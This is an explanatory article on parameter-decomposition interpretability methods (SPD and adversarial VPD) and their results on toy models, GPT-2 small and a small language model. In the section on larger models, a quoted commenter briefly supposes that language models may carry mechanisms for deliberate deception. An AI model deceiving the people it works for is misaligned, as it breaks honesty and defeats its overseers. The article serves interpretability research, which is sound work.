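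Measuring causal importance directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small MLP for each subcomponent to predict it. In most of the experiments, this MLP has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The MLP's only input is the dot product of the subcomponent's read vector with the activations that enter the matrix in the original network. SPD clips the MLP's output to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as $g$.

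In each training step, SPD runs the original network, predicts the importances, draws the masks and adds up the masked subcomponents to get new matrices $W'^1, \dots, W'^L$. It then runs the network with these matrices and compares the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{whole}} = D\bigl(f(x \mid W'^1, \dots, W'^L),\; f(x \mid W^1, \dots, W^L)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is squared error or KL divergence. One set of draws per step was enough. The team had previously used random ablation only to check finished decompositions, until Stefan Heimersheim suggested training on an early version of this loss.

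The whole-network loss is noisy because all the subcomponents have random multipliers at once. SPD therefore adds a layerwise loss, $L_{\text{layerwise}}$, which replaces one matrix at a time with its masked version and compares the network's final outputs. This shouldn't change which decomposition is best, since leaving the other matrices unchanged is equivalent to drawing $r = 1$ for all of their subcomponents. Training takes more compute, however, because each step needs a separate run of the network for every matrix.

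These losses alone would allow the MLPs to give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. SPD therefore charges for importance, and the full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{whole}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p.$$

The toy experiments used $p = 1$ or $p = 2$. A squared penalty works badly on activations because a method can halve the penalty by splitting one feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5. But splitting a subcomponent doubles the penalty if the output needs both halves, because each half then has an importance near 1.

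A subcomponent with an importance of zero still gets a random mask between 0 and 1, so it nearly always takes part in the run, and gradient descent can correct it. In APD, the minimality loss gave no gradient to components outside the top $k$. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think this is one reason SPD trains more reliably.

Clipping the importances has the same problem as hard concrete gates, because an MLP gets no gradient when its output is below 0 or above 1. SPD therefore uses two "leaky" versions of the clip, each of which gives one of the flat regions a slope of 0.01. The masks use the version that leaks below 0, so an output of −5 gives an importance of −0.05, and the reconstruction losses can still raise the output. The penalty uses the version that leaks above 1, so an output of 3 counts as 1.02, and the penalty can still lower it. The first version allows slightly negative masks, but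 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reasoned that this should usually be harmless for a subcomponent that has no effect on the network's output.

### Testing every combination of removals

Completely removing every unimportant subcomponent and comparing the outputs once would not be enough, because the effects of two subcomponents can cancel. For example, if two subcomponents in different matrices contribute +2 and −2 to an output on some input, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 2.

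If SPD gives both an importance of zero, their masks are two independent draws, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the error in the output is $2r_1 - 2r_2$. A uniform draw has a variance of 1/12, so the expected squared error is

$$4\left(\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If both have importance $g$, the expected squared error is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-g)^2$, which reaches zero only at $g = 1$. Raising just one of them from 0 to 1 increases the error from 2/3 to 4/3, because that part then stays at full strength while the other varies. But when both are at 0, the gradient pushes both importances up, so training can raise them together.

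The same mechanism rules out the duplicated weight, which APD's losses could not do. In that example, a weight of 2 is split into the four parts 2, 2, −1 and −1. Suppose SPD marks the first part as important and the rest as unimportant. On an input of 1, random masks on the other three parts give an expected squared error of 0.5. Leaving the weight whole gives zero error at the same importance penalty, so the correct decomposition now has the lower loss.

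Causal importance can also differ from the effect of removing one part from the full network. If two parts back each other up, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. But SPD cannot mark both as unimportant, because some masks would then remove most of both and change the output.

Random draws check all of these combinations only on average. In the example with +2 and −2, the worst masks give a squared error of 4, six times the average. The next method therefore searches for damaging masks.

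### Results on toy models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first repeated the superposition experiments from APD, in which each column of a matrix is a separate mechanism. They also made a harder version of each model by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two layers. The table compares the directions and lengths of the columns with those of the parts each method found. A perfect match would score 1 on both measures.

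| Model | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

SPD almost eliminates the shrinkage. Its penalty applies to the importances rather than the size of the weights, so making a subcomponent smaller does not lower the penalty. The importances may end up slightly too low, but this does little harm because they only set the lowest value a mask can take. In the smallest model, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five came to match the five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, so the researchers did not need to know the right number beforehand.

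The identity matrix is a test of the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. In the model with five features, this matrix acts on two dimensions and does the same thing to every feature, so the correct decomposition has two subcomponents, both active on nearly every input. SPD's importance penalty might seem to favour one subcomponent per feature, since each input would then need one subcomponent instead of two.

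To see why this doesn't work, suppose the features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, in the directions $u_1, \dots, u_5$. The five matrices $u_i u_i^\top$ each pass on one feature unchanged, but they add up to 2.5 times the identity. To satisfy the faithfulness loss, the decomposition would need extra parts to cancel the surplus. The random masks would partly switch on those extra parts, along with the four matrices that the input doesn't use, and the errors would rarely cancel. As expected, SPD found two subcomponents for the identity matrix in this model and ten in the larger one.

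In the model that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function. Each subcomponent used nearly the same neurons, with nearly the same strengths, as the original network did for that function. SPD treated the neurons' output matrix as a single part of rank 50, whereas APD had found a separate part for each function.

SPD also decomposed a deeper version that APD could not handle, with 102 functions spread over three layers of 17 neurons each. It found a subcomponent for each function in every layer's input matrix, and the researchers grouped these into 102 components that each span three layers. Results for the multi-layer models varied with the random seed. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why. According to *SPD paper report*, the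 published log of the training runs, many importances in the three-layer model ended up slightly above zero. These had little effect on the masked network, but they do affect counts of active subcomponents. The researchers planned to have later versions of the code ignore values below a threshold such as 0.1.

In the forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a commenter questioned how much the 100-function model could show. The residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, so the 100 input directions can be linearly independent. A set of 100 rank-one matrices can then read each input without interference from the others. SPD could therefore succeed on the input matrix by finding those directions, without separating anything that overlaps. The commenter also suspected that SPD could never split a matrix into more active parts than its larger dimension.

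One of the developers disagreed with the second point, having obtained far more subcomponents than that from a matrix in a tiny language model. They called this result very preliminary and accepted that none of the paper's toy models directly demonstrates it. They also agreed that the 100-function model was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped". This weakens the evidence from that model and its deeper versions, but not from the superposition models, where SPD recovered five parts from a matrix of rank two.

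### Setting the importance penalty

SPD replaces APD's $k$ with the coefficient $\beta_3$, which sets how strongly causal importance is penalized. Any positive value would work if the losses had no sampling noise, the arithmetic were exact, and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms usually interfere slightly, so $\beta_3$ has to be low enough that small errors don't distort the decomposition and high enough to remove unneeded parts.

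The example with +2 and −2 shows what happens when the importance-minimality coefficient $\beta_3$ is too high. With $\beta_1 = 1$, $p = 1$ and no layerwise loss, the objective for the two parts is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-g)^2 + 2\beta_3 g$, which is lowest at $g = 1 - 1.5\beta_3$. Setting $\beta_3 = 0.01$ gives an importance of 0.985, which is close to correct, but $\beta_3 = 0.4$ gives only 0.4. When $\beta_3$ is 2/3 or more, SPD marks both parts as unimportant, even though removing them causes errors.

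Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey saw both kinds of failure in the 100-function model, for which they chose a coefficient of 0.00001. When the coefficient was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix. When it was too high, the importances dropped far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose. The output matrix also broke into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50, which resembled feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a "math bug" in the clip that leaks below zero, and concluded that negative causal importances were a bad idea.

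For a real network, nobody can tune the coefficient by looking for a known answer. The researchers suggest several indirect checks:

- The network should perform about as well as the original when all of its subcomponents are at full strength, and lose little when they are masked.
- The reconstruction losses should be no larger than the interference one would expect from superposition.
- On most inputs, at least some importances should equal 1. If none do, the price is probably too high.
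- The decomposition should recover any mechanisms that researchers already know, such as the separate entry for each token in a language model's embedding matrix.

If researchers know of no mechanism, they can insert one, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and check whether SPD returns it as a single high-rank part. This would be a useful test, but it would only show that SPD can recover the inserted mechanism. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which announced the method, describes SPD as more robust than APD but says that it still has "non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings.

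### A toy transformer and two sentences in GPT-2 small

None of these toy models contains attention. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They noticed that in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" may enter a value matrix as the same vector. A small MLP that predicts importance from one position at a time would then have to give them the same importance, even though the second is probably more relevant to "manager". They therefore put a small attention layer in front of the MLPs, so that the predicted importance can depend on the rest of the text. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slowed training from about ten steps per second to six.

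Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think SPD should be compatible with any way of predicting importance. Even a powerful predictor can't perform the network's computation by switching parts fully off, because a decomposition that relied on this would fail under random masks.

Christensen and Smith's first test was a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained random tokens and two copies of a special token $s$, one at a random place and one at the end. The model learned to predict the token $m$ that had followed the first $s$. With attention, this takes two steps. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the $s$ before it, which marks $m$ as the token that follows $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ and copies its identity, and the head that does this is called an induction head.

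SPD started with 100 subcomponents for each of the six query, key and value matrices. It ended with one active subcomponent in every matrix except the second layer's value matrix, which had 11. The active subcomponents appeared almost entirely at the positions where the two steps need them. Christensen and Smith think the second layer's value matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of $m$, which can be any of 128 tokens. They also tried singular value decomposition, repeatedly removing the piece whose removal changed the output least, and needed more pieces than with SPD to match the model's output.

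They then examined how the first layer finds the preceding token. The key matrix appeared to match each token with the position after it. When they removed the position information from $m$ before it entered the query matrix, $m$'s attention to the first $s$ fell from 1.0 to 0.09. This result supports their interpretation, and it comes from an intervention on the original computation rather than from the losses that produced the subcomponents.

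The decomposed model reproduced the output almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001. Its attention patterns matched the original's less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. Some of this difference may be harmless. At most positions in the first layer, no query subcomponent is active, so the head spreads its attention evenly when the unimportant parts are removed, and the final answer doesn't depend on what happens at those positions. But the losses compare only the output for the last token, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the intermediate steps match.

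The second test used GPT-2 small and only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the network's weights are irrelevant to both sentences, so training can build a new, smaller computation out of the idle subcomponents instead of finding the original one. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" into the residual stream. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith added losses that replace a random selection of matrices and leave the rest of the original network in place. A shortcut in the last layer then fails whenever that layer keeps its original weights, and may not work with the original weights in other layers. The final objective had seven terms, with coefficients ranging from 0.05 to a million.

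The decomposition used 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. This number understates how much of the network is involved, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still averages over the earlier positions. Christensen and Smith therefore did not compare their result with pruning methods.

In the first MLP layer, they found two subcomponents that were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one that was active only on "Woods". In the original network, they removed the connection from each subcomponent's read direction to its write direction. This made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the edit worked best when they removed one direction for each name. They used 100 other facts to check that the edits were not overfitted to one example.

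They suggest that the network may store these facts in the first MLP layer. The edits show that the connections matter for the prediction, but this could be because the connections help the network recognise the name, which every later step would need. Christensen and Smith found that the edited model still answers "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that prompt doesn't contain the name, so the result fits both explanations. A better test would be to ask the edited model for other facts about Woods.

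Earlier researchers had located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input and then restores selected activations, and had tested the locations by editing the weights there. In their other experiment with these sentences, Christensen and Smith removed the whole MLP layer in which editing the basketball fact worked best, and the model could still predict "basketball". This is a good reason for caution, because editing a layer can change a fact that the model can predict without that layer.

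Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative and note that the right answer is hard to establish even for a small transformer. They tested the reconstruction with random masks and with masks set to the predicted importances. Bushnaq and colleagues later pointed out that no application of SPD had measured whether the output survives adversarially chosen ablations. This matters more in GPT-2 small than in the toy models, because each matrix there had 768 subcomponents. With so many unimportant subcomponents, independently drawn random masks will almost never come close to the most damaging combination.

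## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model, May 2026

Bushnaq and colleagues addressed the weakness of random masks by also searching for damaging ones. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps most of SPD, including its random masks. They had first tried SPD on language models and run into problems that the toy models had not revealed. They then used VPD to decompose the attention and MLP layers of a small language model.

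### Why random ablation is a weak test

Suppose a decomposition marks 100 subcomponents as unimportant on some input. Fifty of them each add 0.1 to the output and the other 50 each subtract 0.1, so they cancel when all are present. SPD multiplies each contribution by its own random number between 0 and 1, which gives the total a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2/12} \approx 0.29$. But removing only the 50 negative subcomponents shifts the output by 5.

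A shift of 5 is 17 standard deviations, so no realistic number of random draws would produce it. The gap widens with the number of parts, because the typical random shift grows with the square root of that number while the worst shift grows in proportion to it. With 10,000 such parts, the typical shift is 2.9 and the worst is 500. An average error of exactly zero would rule out large errors, but in practice the average is never exactly zero.

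Training with random draws also almost never tests the network with nearly all of the unimportant subcomponents off. When there are thousands of them, independent draws leave about half of their total strength in place every time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one decomposition without the adversarial search, with every other setting the same. Its cross-entropy was much worse when the unimportant subcomponents were close to fully off.

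They saw the same weakness when they looked for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". When they tested with random masks, 14 subcomponents seemed to be enough for this prediction. But an adversarial search over the other subcomponents' masks brought the probability below 0.0005.

### Searching for harmful masks

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the masks, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is the causal importance, and calls $r$ the source. Alongside the random sources, it optimises a second set to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The procedure is projected gradient ascent:

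1. Run the network with the current masks and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
2. Compute how the divergence would change if each source were slightly higher.
3. Move every source in the direction that increases the divergence.
4. Clip any source that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat.

In the example with 100 parts, suppose the starting sources shift the output by +0.29. Raising the source of a positive part or lowering the source of a negative part increases the error. The search therefore moves all 50 positive sources towards 1 and all 50 negative sources towards 0, until the shift reaches 5. The search has no effect on a subcomponent with an importance of 1.

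Training can raise the importance of the subcomponents that caused the damage, or change the subcomponents so that their contributions no longer need to cancel. The search therefore tests both the subcomponents and the predictions of which ones are unimportant, as Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out.

VPD uses a persistent search, which keeps its sources from one training step to the next and updates them three times per step. Starting a new search at every step would take a lot of compute, because each round of ascent needs another forward and backward pass. Each subcomponent has a separate source at each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch, for a total of about 1.3 billion numbers. Because the texts change at every step, the sources can improve from step to step without becoming tuned to one text.

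Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but "not principled", because the sources might get stuck at a local maximum during training and no longer expose the real weaknesses. When they evaluate a finished decomposition, they therefore start a new search for each batch and run it for longer.

Random masks still count as much as adversarial ones in the objective. They keep training from stalling early on, and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average. VPD also drops SPD's compute-heavy layerwise loss. For each token position, it masks a random number of the network's 24 matrices, from one to all of them, and leaves the rest whole, so a single run can cover the whole range.

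### Five losses and a leftover component

The objective is a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under harmful masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | The sum of $\lvert g\rvert^p$ over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Needing the same subcomponent on many tokens | 0.0001 |
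| Δ penalty | The size of the weights left over | 10,000,000 |

The last loss concerns parameter faithfulness. SPD's subcomponents add up to the original matrix only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by treating the remainder as a component of its own,

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_{c} U_c^l V_c^{l\top}.$$

This Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain complicated computations that the subcomponents don't capture. To prevent this, VPD fixes its causal importance at zero on every input and includes it in both the random and the adversarial masks. If the network relied on it, those masks would damage the output. The Δ penalty, which is the same as SPD's faithfulness loss, also keeps the component's entries small.

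By the end of training, the entries had a root mean square of about 0.0015. The coefficient is so large that this small remainder contributed about 24 of the total loss of 24.6. The exact coefficient matters little, and Bushnaq and colleagues advise raising it by factors of ten until the subcomponents reproduce the network without the Δ-component.

### One subcomponent doing two jobs

A rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism reads the direction $V_A$ and writes $U$, and another reads $V_B$ and writes $-U$. Their sum, $U(V_A - V_B)^\top$, also has rank one. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are at right angles, inputs for the first mechanism have a positive dot product with the combined read direction $V_A - V_B$, and inputs for the second have a negative one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one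 job when its dot product with the input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

The importance penalty gives training no reason to separate the two. If each mechanism is needed on 500 tokens in a batch and they never coincide, the combined subcomponent is needed 1,000 times. Two separate subcomponents would also be needed 1,000 times in total. The frequency penalty breaks this tie. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each, it is

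$$L_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{c} n_c \log_2(1+n_c), \qquad n_c = \sum_{b,t} |g_{b,t,c}|^p,$$

where $c$ runs over the subcomponents of all matrices. When every importance is 0 or 1, $n_c$ is the number of tokens that need subcomponent $c$. The combined version then contributes $1000 \log_2 1001 \approx 9967$ to the sum, and the separated version contributes $2 \times 500 \log_2 501 \approx 8969$. Separation saves about one unit per use. If both halves were needed on all 1,000 tokens, however, splitting would double the penalty, so a genuine single mechanism has no reason to break up.

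Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of description length. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error each time the network uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent must be stored more precisely to keep the total error below a fixed limit. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. They say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best choice. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, so rank and frequency serve as stand-ins.

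### Annealing and tuning

The importance penalty and the frequency penalty both raise importances to the power $p$, which falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 contributes only 0.01, so there is little pressure to reduce it to zero. At $p = 0.4$, it contributes 0.40, and lowering it to zero reduces the penalty about twice as much as lowering an importance from 1 to 0.6. The penalty therefore acts more like a count of the subcomponents in use.

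A low $p$ is closer to what the method is meant to minimise, but training is much easier with a high one. One likely reason is that a low $p$ would eliminate subcomponents with small importances before they became useful. Because $p$ is annealed, the number of active subcomponents starts high and keeps falling, so researchers can't predict the final sparsity from that number early in a run. The importance loss is a better predictor.

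When Bushnaq and colleagues apply VPD to a new model, they usually need to tune the coefficient of the importance penalty, the main learning rate and the learning rate of the adversarial search the most. If the importance coefficient is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the network badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The frequency coefficient interacts with the importance coefficient because raising either makes the decomposition sparser. They suggest starting with the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient. When the frequency coefficient is too low, they tend to get fewer subcomponents, each with several functions.

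VPD also avoids the bug in SPD's clip by keeping every mask between 0 and 1. A switched-off subcomponent receives a gradient only when that gradient would raise its importance.

VPD predicts importances with one large transformer instead of SPD's many small MLPs. The transformer takes the inputs to all 24 matrices, at every position in the text, and outputs the importance of every subcomponent. It has eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the layers it helps to decompose. Researchers discard it when they only want to inspect the subcomponents, but it adds heavily to the compute needed for training, and they expect larger models to need larger predictors.

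### Decomposing a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left the embedding and unembedding matrices whole. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the number used to train the model.

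VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On a typical token, about 205 had an importance above zero, or 2.1% of those alive. That is eight or nine per matrix, where the rank can be as high as 768.

Layer 1 (counting from 0) had only 848 live subcomponents and used 19 per token, while the other layers had between 1,943 and 3,709 and used between 45 and 92. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of layer 1 is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents seem to interact with one another unusually often.

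To measure how well the subcomponents reproduce the model, the researchers calculated the model's cross-entropy loss under several kinds of mask, always leaving out the Δ-component. They also reported pretraining compute recovered, which is the percentage of training at which the original model had the same loss as the masked model.

| Subcomponents kept | Cross-entropy | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
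| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all subcomponents at full strength, the loss is almost the same as the original model's, so the Δ-component matters very little. Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability given to the correct next token by about a fifth on (geometric) average. This drop is modest for a model running on around 2% of its live subcomponents. The gap looks larger in terms of training compute, because the last small improvements in loss take up most of a model's training. The important subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the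 original model did 12% of the way through training.

The loss is 2.84 with random masks, which keep random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents, and 2.94 with the important parts only, so the unimportant subcomponents together still do something useful.

VPD's training doesn't directly optimise any of the figures measured with only the important parts in use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily make reconstruction from those parts almost perfect by adding it to the training objective. The result would mean little, because training could then build subcomponents that imitate the model's output without corresponding to its computations. For comparison, they cite an earlier experiment that recovered 10% of pretraining compute after replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, a wide, sparsely active layer that reproduces activations. VPD replaced 24 matrices and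 recovered about as much or more, but GPT-4 is so much larger and was trained so differently that this is weak evidence about which method is better.

### How much robustness is enough?

The results are much worse in the adversarial tests, in which Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful masks on a batch of 128 texts, using the same sources for every text. The masks could alter each subcomponent only to the extent that VPD had marked it as unimportant.

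| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The masked model's writing still makes some sense after 20 steps, but after 160 its predictions are far worse than random guessing. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model.

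They regard this as a limitation and think much higher robustness is achievable, but they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In the example with 100 parts, suppose the parts are mechanisms for unrelated tasks that share neurons through superposition. On any input that doesn't need them, each adds a little interference, which mostly cancels, so it would be natural to call all 100 unimportant. But a search that removes only the negative ones can still shift the output by 5, so a method that required complete robustness would have to mark idle mechanisms as important.

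Trying the same mask on other inputs can distinguish harmless interference from a flawed decomposition. If a flaw makes the same 50 parts negative on every input, one mask shifts the output by 5 every time. If the signs come only from interference and are reshuffled from one input to the next, a mask that shifts the first output by 5 will typically shift the next by only about 0.5. VPD's evaluation therefore shares its sources across a whole batch, to penalise masks that do damage on many texts and ignore those that exploit the details of one.

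Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals people would make in practice. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that a model uses for biology and expect its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same. That choice doesn't depend on the interference on a text about cooking, so it is very unlikely to match the worst mask for that text. If it does, the edited model will misbehave on a few inputs and work as expected on the rest.

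A second, more demanding use is to combine explanations of different texts. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text. To combine the two explanations, the model should still give both outputs when both sets are present. For each text, this keeps some subcomponents that are unimportant to it and removes others, in a pattern that is neither random nor chosen to do harm. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to build a global account of the model this way. They propose focusing future searches on masks made from the subcomponents that other texts need, which would test this use directly.

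The argument against requiring complete robustness is sound, but it doesn't justify dismissing the measured failure. The masks that raised the divergence to 40 were shared by 128 texts, which was supposed to rule out attacks on the noise in individual texts. This suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws, although the search can adjust tens of thousands of sources and might still be exploiting peculiarities of those 128 texts. Applying the same masks to new texts would help to distinguish these explanations. If the damage largely disappeared, the failure would look like interference. If it persisted, some of the subcomponents marked unimportant would matter.

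The number of search steps is also a poor standard for how much robustness to require. It measures how hard someone looked for a bad mask, which has no clear relation to how likely anyone is to use that mask. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer. Their practical standard works reasonably well for editing a model, because one can test the edited model afterwards. It helps less with claims that a small set of subcomponents accounts for everything the model does on an input, since those claims cover removals nobody has tried.

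### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main activation-based alternative for explaining MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose.

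Under standard training, VPD's loss rose less than either transcoder's at any given level of sparsity. This was true whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or the total number of parameters in the active parts. The choice of measure matters because a VPD subcomponent covers one of an MLP's two matrices, whereas a single cross-layer feature can write to several layers.

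However, standard transcoders are trained to match the activations at each layer, while VPD is trained to match the model's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained more transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output. Some replaced only one layer at a time. Others replaced all four layers at once, with separate sets trained for two cases. In one, later transcoders received the original model's activations (clean inputs), and in the other, they received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders (propagated errors). The table gives the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

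| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Transcoder, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Transcoder, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders outperform VPD when tested on the objective they were trained on, but most of them become several times worse when the test changes. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with propagated errors learns to correct the mistakes of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own layer. VPD is less able to correct earlier mistakes because its masked network consists of pieces of the original matrices and uses the original nonlinearities.

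VPD's steadiness is also partly due to its training, which masks a different random selection of matrices at every position and so resembles the conditions of all three tests. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three might be steadier as well. VPD also had the advantage of more training data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for the transcoders. Another advantage is that it chooses its active subcomponents using a very large transformer with access to every layer and the whole text, including later tokens, whereas a transcoder chooses its features using a simple linear map of one layer's input.

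It is also odd that VPD's loss rises by at least 0.32 in these tests, even though it rose by only 0.23 with all 24 matrices restricted to their important subcomponents. The reason isn't obvious, and the discrepancy makes small differences between the methods hard to interpret. The large differences between matched and mismatched tests are more convincing. They show that a low reconstruction error on one test is weak evidence that a replacement computes what the original layer does.

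### Prospects for larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the forum LessWrong and wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" to be applied to models that people care about. In an early outside test, described in *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one MLP matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They then gave a language model sets of five text examples, four on which one subcomponent was active and one on which a different subcomponent was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, which is no better than chance.

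They attribute VPD's failure to the final output being too distant a signal for training a decomposition of a matrix deep inside a network. Adding a loss that compares the matrix's own output before and after decomposition did improve VPD's results. But they were comparing VPD with their own method, and VPD is sensitive to several settings, so part of the failure could be due to tuning.

Larger models may also be harder to decompose because of how often they use their mechanisms. In the forum discussion, a commenter worried that VPD depends on each mechanism mattering for only a few tokens, while the mechanisms most worth finding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much of the time. One of the developers replied that VPD can find mechanisms in constant use. In this model, it found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens and are active on nearly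 every token. But the developer agreed that VPD would have trouble separating many mechanisms in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Filan's example of the steering wheel and the speedometer raised the same difficulty for APD, and searching for harmful masks does not remove it.

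## Whether there is one right decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, so the result of a parameter decomposition depends on the criteria for choosing among them. If only one decomposition meets the criteria, it is fair to say that the method discovers the network's parts. If many do, different runs could select different ones.

The best evidence that there is one right decomposition to find comes from toy models. SPD recovered five columns almost exactly from a matrix of rank two, and the experiments in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gave the same result with different random seeds. The identity matrix that the researchers inserted into this model is a partial exception. SPD correctly split it into two subcomponents, but any two rank-one matrices that sum to the identity would do equally well, because nearly every input needs both. So at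 best there is one right set of whole components, and researchers can find it only after grouping the subcomponents that always act together.

### Ruling out a lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that looks perfect but would be useless. Each training input $x$ gets a made-up component $\theta_x$, which produces the network's output on $x$ by itself and is marked as important only on $x$. One last component, marked as unimportant on every input, is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the other components. This decomposition adds up to the network and needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table of the training data. Someone could build it without looking inside the network, and it would fail on new inputs.

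A layer that copies two numbers shows how testing every combination of removals excludes such a table. Suppose the data contain the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A lookup table for this layer could consist of

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad D=-C.$$

Each of $A$, $B$ and $C$ copies one of the three inputs, and $D$ cancels the surplus. This lookup table needs only one component for each input, while the sensible split into $A$ and $B$ needs two for the input $(1,1)$. The table would therefore score better if researchers tested only with all the unimportant components off. But it fails when $A$ is on together with $C$, because the input $(1,1)$ then gives $(2,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$.

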